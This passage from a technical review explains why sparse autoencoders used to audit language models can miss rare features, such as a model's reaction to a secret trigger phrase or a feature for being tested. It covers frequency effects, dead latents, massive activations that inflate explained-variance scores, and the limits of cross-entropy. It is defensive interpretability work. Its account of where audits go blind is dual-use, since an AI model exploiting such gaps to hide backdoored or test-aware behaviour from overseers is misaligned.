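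Leask and colleagues' "make sure" example suggests a check that takes little compute when both SAEs read the same activations. The auditor can compare each SAE's error on tokens where the suspicious latent fires with its error on other tokens. If the narrow SAE's error rises much more on the latent's tokens than the wide SAE's does, the narrow SAE is probably missing the feature, and the auditor should use the wider dictionary at least at that layer.

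## Why do rare features go missing?

A dictionary that is too narrow has to leave some features out, and training mostly leaves out the rare ones. This is a problem for auditors because some of what they look for, such as a model's reaction to a secret trigger phrase, may almost never come up in ordinary text. Even a wide enough dictionary can miss a rare feature, because the training data contains few examples of it and the usual fixes for idle latents can erase a latent that had learned it.

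### What a latent is worth to the loss

Suppose a feature appears on a share $p$ of tokens and adds a vector of squared length $a^2$ each time. A latent that captures it perfectly lowers the average squared error by $p\,a^2$. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, built a model of how an SAE divides up its latents on this basis. With $n_i$ latents assigned to feature $i$ and a width of $M$, the loss is

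$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = M$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss from feature $i$ on a token where it is active. In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction of strength 1, one latent rebuilds it perfectly, and each active latent incurs a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$. A latent for feature $i$ then lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best use of $M$ latents is to give one to each of the $M$ most common features.

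Rare features go missing because the autoencoder has a limited number of latents, and latents for common features reduce the training loss more. A latent for a feature that appears on 1% of tokens reduces the loss 100,000 times as much as a latent for one that appears once in 10 million tokens. Even an extra latent that removes only 0.001% of the common feature's squared length from the error helps as much as one that captures the rare feature completely. The sparsity penalty doesn't exclude rare features, because a latent for a rare feature incurs the penalty only on the few tokens where it fires, and would still be worth having if width were unlimited.

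Michaud and colleagues assume that features are perpendicular and that latents don't mix or absorb them, though they concede that this isn't true of real SAEs. But their main prediction, that SAEs learn features roughly in order of frequency, fits what other researchers have found.

### How common does a concept have to be?

The best evidence from a large model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and looked for a latent specific to each concept. For each one, they gave Sonnet a prompt naming the concept, had a language model label the five most active latents, and asked a person whether any label singled out the concept.

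The wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent for a concept passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A latent counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for even odds, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
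| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens has about an even chance of having its own latent in the widest dictionary. Halving the number of live latents roughly doubles how common a concept must be to have the same chance. In a Llama Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents, the concept would have to be about 76 times as common. This estimate is risky because the rule comes from one layer of one model, but it is clear enough that a concept must be more common to get its own latent when there are fewer live latents.

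Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the widest dictionary. So a model can know a concept that has no latent of its own. The reconstruction may still contain that concept as a combination of other latents. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City, but an auditor would have to notice the combination.

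The SAEs were trained on much the same mix of text as Claude, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept lacked a latent because it was rare in the SAE's training data or because it was rare in Claude's. This matters for anyone hoping to fix the problem with better SAE training data, because a model might represent a concept only weakly if it was rare in its own, and then $a^2$ would be small as well as $p$.

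Synthetic data removes that ambiguity, because the researchers choose the features and their strengths. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 known features, which appeared in anywhere from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one for every feature. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common.

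Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same three types also failed when every feature was equally common. In that case, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200 features. The TopK results show the effect of rarity more clearly. With the same width and average number of active features, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when they were equally common but only 43% when their frequencies were uneven. With uneven frequencies, the rarer half of the features produces only about 0.7% of all firings, which explains why training failed to recover the other 57%.

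Other researchers now build this expectation into their benchmarks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide synthetic data with 16,384 features but recommend testing SAEs that have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the first 4,096 features. The pattern also appears with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE with no proper latent for birds with purple underparts, which appear in very few of the photographs.

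### Families of features that take many latents

Widening an SAE may add fewer features than the number of new latents suggests. A model might represent the time of day as a point on a circle rather than along a single direction. Michaud and colleagues call such a continuous family a feature manifold. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, each latent covered a short arc, and dozens of latents could each reduce the loss a little further. If the family is common, adding another latent for it can reduce the loss more than adding one for a rare feature.

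To see how bad this could get, suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce the loss on one family as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the width. If it is smaller, extra latents pile up on the common families and the number of features discovered grows only as

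$$D(M) \propto M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single common family limited a dictionary of 100 million latents to only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs behave like this, and their own experiments give some reason to doubt it. The worst cases came from families whose members all have the same strength. When strength also varied, which is probably more realistic, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. Latents crowded onto one family should also point in nearly the same direction, but few latents in Google's first Gemma Scope suite had such close neighbors.

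Their estimate of $\alpha$ also looks too pessimistic. They measured how quickly firing frequency falls with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs, got slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and concluded that $\alpha$ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, in which case latents wouldn't pile up. This weakens the case that feature families are a major cause of missing rare features, but doesn't settle it, because the slopes cover only ranks 100 to 10,000 and the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features.

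### One case in 10 million tokens

An SAE can learn a feature only if the feature appears in its training data, even when it has spare latents. If a feature for a trigger phrase exists at only one layer and fires once in 10 million tokens, the number of examples the SAE can learn from depends on how it is trained.

| Training | Tokens from that layer | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| A wide SAE from the first Gemma Scope suite | 8 billion | 800 |
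| An SAE for one layer, as in Group-SAE's baseline | 1 billion | 100 |
| One dictionary shared by three layers | 333 million | 33 |
| A borrowed SAE with a moderate fine-tune | 100 million | 10 |
| A borrowed SAE with a very short fine-tune | 5 million | 0.5 |

The shared dictionary gets a third as many examples of the feature because Group-SAE takes each token's activation from one randomly chosen layer. If the feature kept the same direction through all three layers, the dictionary would get all 100 examples, so the shortcut doesn't harm features that persist. A single-layer feature has fewer examples and also makes up a smaller share of the training data, one in 30 million activations, so a latent for it lowers the loss only a third as much.

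If a feature appears on average once every 10 million tokens, a 100-million-token fine-tune gives the new layer's SAE about ten examples of it. Ghilardi and colleagues also fine-tuned at a third of the usual learning rate. Five million tokens were enough to adapt the Mistral base SAE to its chat model, but a sample of that size would have a 61% chance of containing no examples of the feature.

How many cases a latent needs is an open question. Templeton and colleagues reason that if the number is fixed, training text has to grow in proportion to the number of features the SAE should learn. Actual training budgets may grow more slowly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that for GPT-4 the number of tokens needed for the loss to level off grew only as about the 0.65th power of the width. A dictionary ten times as wide would then train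 on about 4.5 times as much text, so each latent would get less than half as much. They point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually learn from almost no tokens.

Rare features also learn more slowly than common ones. Each update to a latent's decoder direction is averaged over tokens, so latents that fire less often get proportionally smaller updates. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proved that under plain gradient descent, the ratio of the slowest to the fastest learning time in the dictionary is at least the ratio of the most common feature's frequency to the rarest's. For the 1% feature and the trigger phrase, that frequency ratio is 100,000. Adam, the optimizer that most SAE training uses, rescales the updates, but in a simplified case the ratio of learning times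 is still at least the square root of the frequency ratio, or about 300.

The BeFOND training method compensates for how rarely some latents fire by dividing each update by roughly how often the latent fires. After 1,000 updates, it scored 0.28 out of 1 for detecting the rarest quarter of features in SynthSAEBench, which was higher than versions with ordinary gradients scored after 100,000. This is promising, but the rarest features in that benchmark fire about once in 2,000 samples, or 5,000 times as often as the trigger phrase. BeFOND also needs more computation per token, and no training rule can make up for cases missing from the training text.

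Reconstruction quality can level off early in training, while most of an SAE's latents still differ from those that longer training would produce. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 to 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 25 to 50 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as 500 million. But only 2% of the latents in the 5-million-token SAE strictly matched a latent in the 500-million-token SAE, and only 29% did at 50 million tokens.

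Paulo and Belrose found that two full training runs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their latents, so the 29% is less alarming than it sounds. The 2% is harder to dismiss. Both figures come from SAEs that started from random weights, so they don't apply directly to borrowed ones, and Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether rare latents took longer to settle. Still, anyone who stops a fine-tune when the reconstruction error levels off may stop before the dictionary has learned what is new in that layer.

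### Latents that never fire

A latent is dead if it hasn't fired over a set number of training tokens, often 10 million. A dead latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient and can't revive it. A dictionary with many dead latents therefore has fewer usable latents than its size suggests.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many of these deaths to the moment before training starts. A latent's score on an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ splits into two parts:

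$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the latent's row of the encoder. The $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}$ part is the same for every token. If the mean is large compared with the variation around it, a latent that happens to point away from the mean has a negative score on every token and never fires. With TopK, a latent can have positive scores and still die, because the latents best aligned with the mean always outscore it.

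Subtracting the mean from the activations before training removes this cause. For AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, it reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, so dead latents are mostly a solved problem for language models, at least at moderate widths.

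Researchers also use remedies that act during training. **Resampling** gives dead latents new weights that point toward activations the SAE reconstructs badly. An **auxiliary loss** trains some of the dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error, which gives them a gradient again. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without any remedy. When they used an auxiliary loss and initialized each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction, only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million. In the same year, Templeton and colleagues reported 65% dead latents in a dictionary of 34 million.

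Comparable rates for the large public suites are hard to find. In Paulo and colleagues' labeling sample, 15% of latents never fired, which gives some idea. Michaud and colleagues found latents that didn't fire for more than 250 million tokens in one Gemma Scope SAE with 262,000 latents, but didn't count them all.

Having few dead latents doesn't show that an SAE covers rare features. Vafaii and colleagues compared several types of SAE on synthetic data, each with 4,096 latents. At the benchmark's standard setting, the SAEs with an L1 penalty had no dead latents, yet their directions matched the true features worst, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.60. BatchTopK SAEs had around 45 dead latents and averaged about 0.72.

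The remedies can also do harm, because a latent for a very rare feature looks dead. A latent that detects the trigger phrase perfectly should fire once on average in a window of 10 million tokens. If occurrences of the phrase are independent, the latent has an $e^{-1} \approx 37\%$ chance of not firing in a given window. If training reset every latent that didn't fire in a window, this one would have about a 1% chance of avoiding a reset for ten windows, or 100 million tokens.

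Sharing a dictionary across layers makes this worse. If three layers share one, the latent should fire only once every 30 million activations, and the chance of a silent window rises to 72%. Clustering can raise it even further. If a trigger phrase appeared ten times in one document and then not at all for the next 100 million tokens, about 90% of windows would be silent.

Real training runs disturb silent latents less than this, since resampling happens only occasionally and an auxiliary loss doesn't reset anything. But an auxiliary loss may still pull a silent latent toward the largest average error, which is unlikely to come from a rare feature. A longer window would protect latents that track rare features. With a window of 50 million tokens, the chance that such a latent in the single-layer SAE stays silent throughout falls below 1%, although latents that really are dead then stay idle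 for longer.

A latent that survives training can still go unlabeled if it never fires in the labeling sample. If it fires on average once per 10 million tokens, there is a 37% chance that it won't fire in a sample of that size. Collecting the 40 passages that Paulo and colleagues used per label would take about 400 million tokens.

### Training on chosen text

If a feature is too rare in ordinary text for an SAE to learn, one remedy is to train on text where it is common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start from a general SAE and a small seed set of examples, search a large collection of text for similar passages, and finetune the SAE on what they find. They call the result a specialized SAE. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens from research papers to find 13.9 million tokens of web text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword,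 especially when they tested the SAE on a different style of physics text.

This might help because it makes the rare feature more common in the training data. If a search of a billion tokens finds all 100 cases of the trigger phrase and puts them in a finetuning set of 10 million tokens, the phrase goes from appearing once in 10 million tokens to once in 100,000. A latent for it would then reduce the average loss by 100 times as much.

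Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing the loss itself. An ordinary loss is the average over the $N$ tokens in a batch. Their tilted loss gives more weight to the tokens that the SAE handles worst:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

Suppose 999 tokens in a batch of 1,000 have a loss of 1, and one token with a rare feature has a loss of 5. An ordinary average gives that token 0.1% of the weight, while $t = 2$ gives it 75%. For very large $t$, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest loss. On a tiny model trained on children's stories, giving high-loss tokens more weight reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. The latents also became broader, which helps with detecting a concept but makes it harder to change one thing at a time. A token can have a large loss without containing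 an important feature, so some of the extra weight probably goes to tokens that are merely odd.

The most practical test used a small classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues removed the latents that carried gender information and measured accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst, such as male nurses. To specialize the SAEs, they retrieved 8 million tokens using five biographies as the seed.

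| SAEs | Worst-group accuracy | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | |
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to one eighth of the width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, same reduced width | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The reduced-width rows are the most relevant to low-compute dictionaries. Keeping only 4,096 of 32,768 latents did a lot of damage, and finetuning on 8 million well-chosen tokens repaired most of it. But cutting latents from a finished SAE does more damage than training a narrow one from the start, because the narrow SAE would spread its latents over the most useful features. At full width, the advantage of specializing nearly disappears once the classifier is retrained. Gender is also a common concept, so the experiment tests whether an SAE can adapt to a particular kind of text more than whether it can find something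 that occurs once in 10 million tokens.

Muhamed and colleagues tested coverage of rarer concepts by checking, for each token in the physics papers, whether some latent strongly promoted it as the next token. The specialized SAE covered many more of the rare tokens than an SAE finetuned on ordinary web text, and these tokens often belonged to physics concepts. The tilted loss further increased the share of rare tokens covered. This test measures vocabulary, so it would miss a rare concept that has no characteristic word.

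An auditor needs a seed to train a specialized SAE, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative seed can make the SAE miss relevant concepts. An auditor who already has good examples of the exact concept could train a linear probe on them instead. Specialized SAEs are most useful to an auditor who suspects a general area, such as conversations about testing AI models, but doesn't know which concepts the model uses there. They can't help find a trigger phrase in an area nobody thought to search.

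## What does a low reconstruction error leave out?

A dictionary can lose a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens without any visible change in its scores. The reason lies in what FVU averages. Choose perpendicular directions that together span the activation space. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the activations along direction $k$, and $\text{FVU}_k$ the fraction of that variance that the reconstruction misses. Then

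$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\,\text{FVU}_k}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

so each direction counts in proportion to how much the activations vary along it.

Take the trigger-phrase feature again, and suppose that when it fires it adds a vector whose squared length is 5% of the typical variance. That is a lot for one feature. Without a latent for it, the error on that token grows by 0.05 of the typical variance. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is

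$$10^{-7} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-9}$$

or 5 billionths. An FVU of 0.182 would become 0.182000005. A dictionary would have to lose 2 million such features before its FVU rose by 0.01. Most evaluations would not even include a case, since a test set of 200,000 tokens has about a 2% chance of containing one.

Group-SAE's FVU was about 0.015 higher than that of separate SAEs. The difference could come from slightly noisier reconstruction of common features, the loss of a great many rare ones, or both, and we can't tell which from the FVU alone.

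### When one direction has nearly all the variance

Variance weighting can hide errors on common features too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan examined the middle layers of ten language models and found that the first principal component, the single direction along which the activations vary most, accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance.

Most of the variance comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values that early MLPs write into a few coordinates on a few tokens, often at the start of a text. These values depend little on what the text is about, and other tokens attend to the tokens that carry them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, fewer than 2% of tokens have massive activations, but these tokens dominate the variance because it is an average of squared distances from the mean.

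Call the dominant direction's share of the variance $w$, and call everything outside it the content. The weighted average then has two terms:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

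$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888, so the true error on the content is nearly 900 times the reported error. The SAE explains 99.96% of the variance overall but misses 33% of the content. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on every model Delisle and Tan checked.

| Model | Dominant direction's share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
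|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.010 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |

The Qwen SAE is the best in the table by total FVU and the Gemma SAE is the worst, but the Qwen SAE is the worst by content. These SAEs are small, with four latents per dimension and 5 million training tokens, so larger ones should miss less of the content. However, the ratio depends almost entirely on $w$, even for a better SAE.

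Most of the large public suites avoid the problem, largely because of how their makers select or normalize tokens. Llama Scope excludes the special token at the start of each text, and its content error is only 2–6% higher than its total error, so the estimate that about a third of the variance is missing at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B still holds. In Gemma Scope 2, however, the content error is typically about twice the total error.

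### The most important latents may be accidents

Massive activations also distort rankings of latents. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the model's cross-entropy rose. They then looked for each of the 50 most important latents in SAEs trained from other random starting weights, counting a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 latents picked at random.

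The explanation is that an SAE can rebuild one direction in infinitely many ways. Let the dominant direction be $\mathbf{v}$, and suppose that an activation has length $a$ along it. One latent pointing along $\mathbf{v}$ would be enough. But two latents that tilt away from $\mathbf{v}$ by the same angle $\theta$, on opposite sides, do equally well, because their sideways parts cancel:

$$a\,\mathbf{v} = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\mathbf{d}_+ + \mathbf{d}_-), \qquad \mathbf{d}_\pm = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

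where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. Each training run can end up with a different $\mathbf{u}$. Deleting one of the two latents leaves the other's sideways part with nothing to cancel it, and the squared error becomes $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$. At a tilt of 80 degrees this is $8.3\,a^2$, whereas deleting both latents costs only $a^2$. So the latent looks enormously important when someone removes it, although all it does is help to rebuild a direction that says little about the text.

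About 1% of the live latents in each model belong to this group. On tokens with massive activations, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B had room for 64 active latents and used about 63 of them on the dominant direction.

The sparsity rule matters because tilted latents need larger activations, which TopK doesn't penalize. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error.

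An auditor who removes latents one at a time and reads the labels of the most damaging ones would end up studying artifacts. Delisle and Tan tested whether five latents from the top 50 could switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". With the ordinary ranking, the success rate was 0% on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When they excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction, it rose to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. On Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, it was about 65% with either ranking.

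Dropping those latents requires no retraining. A more thorough remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring top-50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it also cut the content error by 34% and the cross-entropy increase by 44%. The other models gained much less, with content error falling by 1–5%. So the remedy fixes the ranking and makes the hidden error visible, but leaves most of that error in place.

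Choosing by total FVU can even lead researchers to reject a better dictionary. Whitening rescales the activations so that directions have more nearly equal variance. In one comparison, it reduced the content error for Qwen-2.5-7B by 39% but raised total FVU to 2.4 times its previous value.

### What this means for shared and borrowed dictionaries

The main experiments on shared dictionaries and on transfer between layers used Pythia models, which have strong massive activations. Their published scores cover the whole activation, with no separate score for the content. In Pythia-160M, the dominant direction accounts for 10% of the variance at layer 0 and 93% by layer 3. It stays above 87% through layer 8, then drops to 45% at layer 10.

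This could make sharing and borrowing look safer than they are. If an early MLP writes the dominant direction once and the residual stream carries it forward, an SAE from one middle layer can rebuild most of the variance at the next layer without capturing anything else about that layer. Suppose $w$ is 0.93 and a shortcut raises the content error from 0.15 to 0.20. The amount of content the dictionary misses grows by a third, but total FVU rises by only $0.07 \times 0.05 = 0.0035$.

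Correcting the published scores with the formula would be a mistake. Group-SAE's FVU on Pythia-160M was 0.108. Multiplying it by the ratio of 14.5 from the table gives 1.57, which would make the SAE far worse than guessing the average, so the settings must differ. One likely difference is text length, because massive activations cluster at the start of a text and longer texts dilute them. For a public Pythia-160M SAE, Delisle and Tan measured a ratio of 8.1 with texts of 128 tokens, 3.0 with 512 and 1.5 with 2,049. Definitions of FVU also vary. The published scores may hide a lot of content error or very little, so they can't rule out that a shortcut lost something.

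Measuring the content error directly would be easy for Group-SAE, since its SAEs are public and 50,000 activations are enough to estimate the dominant direction. This would make comparisons between dictionaries much fairer, but the trigger phrase would still have almost no effect on the measured error. With $w$ at 0.93, removing the dominant direction multiplies the feature's weight by about 14, from 5 billionths to 70 billionths.

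### What the error contains

An auditor could ignore a large content error if it were mostly noise that had no effect on the model's output.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error they could predict from the activation itself. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B and skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, which leaves out the massive activations at the start. They then fitted a matrix $B$ so that

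$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx B\,\mathbf{x}$$

If no latent represents a feature, the reconstruction error should contain the feature's direction multiplied by its strength, and a matrix can recover that product from $\mathbf{x}$ by projection.

The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half overall. Narrower dictionaries had more predictable errors. In the middle layers, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the predictable part of the error but left the unpredictable part about the same size. Engels and colleagues infer that features that don't yet have a latent are mostly in the predictable part.

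To check this, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts of one SAE's error. The SAE for the predictable part had an FVU of 0.54, against 0.59 for the unpredictable part, and its labels were about 5 percentage points better at predicting where its latents fired. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are too small to justify treating the unpredictable part as free of features. Part of it may be structure that no list of single directions can describe, and they suggest that SAEs may never learn such structure, however wide they become. A stronger encoder lowered the total FVU by only 3–5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

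They found that large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as small ones do. An auditor who uses a wide SAE to double-check a narrow one will therefore probably get the worst reconstructions on the same tokens, even though the wide SAE has features that the narrow one lacks.

Specialized text gives better evidence that the error includes features an SAE could learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Google's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the general SAEs had larger errors, and a matrix could predict more of that error. The clinical SAEs had evidently learned some of this predictable structure as latents. A general SAE can therefore have a fairly low average error and still leave out much of what the model represents about medicine. The same could be true of conversations about AI testing.

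Researchers often call the error "dark matter", but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, papers use the term for several quantities that aren't interchangeable. In particular, a matrix that predicts half of the error's variance doesn't show that half of the model's features are missing. The prediction is itself an average weighted by variance. Engels and colleagues fitted their matrices on 150,000 activations, which would almost certainly contain no example of the trigger phrase.

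### How the error affects the model

Wes Gurnee's experiments on GPT-2 suggested that later layers use the directions in which an SAE makes its mistakes. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors pathological, and the result puzzled other researchers because it seemed to mean that SAEs go wrong in especially harmful ways.

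Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that random directions are too easy a comparison because they don't reflect how much more real activations vary in some directions than in others. They repeated the experiment on about 2 million tokens, moving each activation along the difference between two activations from elsewhere in the data, and most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAE errors did almost exactly as much damage as these more realistic changes, though the match varied considerably between layers.

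This solves most of Gurnee's puzzle, but it shouldn't reassure an auditor much. If features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of the model's own features, so SAE errors disturb GPT-2 about as much as a random mixture of its features would. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the errors are harmless noise.

Engels and colleagues found a compatible result on Gemma-2-9B when they added the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error back to the reconstruction one at a time. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. So even the part that nobody knows how to turn into latents contains information that the model uses.

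The size of the error is still a poor guide to whether latents explain a behavior. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how well the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect. Across six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B, the correlation between reconstruction error (FVU) and errors in predicting the sign of the combined effect was between −0.01 and −0.11 on three simple language tasks. A low FVU was therefore almost no help in judging whether a prediction would have the right sign. A measure built for this purpose had higher but still modest correlations of 0.27 to 0.43.

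### Why cross-entropy also misses rare behavior

Cross-entropy measures an effect on the model, so it avoids the worst problem with explained variance. Poduval and colleagues found that SAEs with lower explained variance could give better predictions. But cross-entropy, like explained variance, is an average over tokens, usually from ordinary web text.

Suppose that the trigger phrase makes a model write a harmful answer of 200 tokens, and that a reconstruction without the trigger feature raises the loss on each of those tokens by 3. That is a complete failure to reproduce the behavior. If it happens once in 10 million tokens, the average loss rises by

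$$\frac{200 \times 3}{10^7} = 0.00006$$

For comparison, Delisle and Tan's ordinary SAE for GPT-2 raised the loss by 0.08, more than a thousand times as much. Even the smaller increase would appear only if the test text contained the harmful answers. Ordinary text doesn't, so the measured increase would normally be zero.

Some features have little effect on the next token even when they fire. For example, a model may have a feature that represents being tested but affects its output only later, when it either refuses a request or complies. Until then, the model could still predict the text well from a reconstruction that erases this feature.

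Cross-entropy also depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If the reconstruction leaves that probability at 0.2 but moves the other 0.8 from words that begin a refusal to words that begin a helpful answer, the cross-entropy doesn't change. Comparing the full distributions with and without the SAE would reveal the shift. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

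Many papers make the increase in loss look smaller by reporting the percentage of loss "recovered" relative to deleting the activation. If a model's loss is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE and 12 with the activation deleted, the SAE has recovered 90%, although an increase from 2 to 3 is very bad. Massive activations make this percentage more misleading. When Delisle and Tan replaced only the dominant direction's value with its average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. An SAE reconstructs that direction easily, which raises the percentage recovered even if the SAE misses other information.

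An auditor can do better by measuring KL divergence on text where the behavior of interest occurs. If a model refuses a certain request, the auditor can check whether it still refuses when it runs on the reconstructed activations. This is a sensible test, but only for behaviors the auditor already knows about.

### Training for the effect on the output

If squared error is the wrong target, SAEs can instead be trained to preserve the model's output. End-to-end SAEs, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, do this by running the rest of the model on the reconstruction and minimizing the KL divergence from the original output. The loss then rewards using a latent for a direction that has little variance but strongly affects the next-token prediction, but not for a large direction that later layers ignore.

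The reconstruction can produce the right output through different computations in the later layers. A variant of the method therefore also penalizes differences in those layers' activations. That should matter to auditors, who want to know how the model reached its answer.

End-to-end training has not clearly produced better latents. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along the decoder directions of three kinds of SAE and measured how much the output changed. They expected end-to-end latents to have the strongest effects, but with about 30 active latents per token, those from the plain end-to-end SAE had the weakest. They caution that comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given number.

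End-to-end training also takes more compute, because each SAE needs its own forward and backward runs of the model, whereas ordinary SAEs can share one run. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) estimates that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer can take up to 48 times as much compute with end-to-end training as with ordinary training. It proposes a version that needs less compute, in which the KL term is used only in a short finetune of an ordinary SAE. Results on interpretability tests were mixed and depended on the type of SAE and the task.

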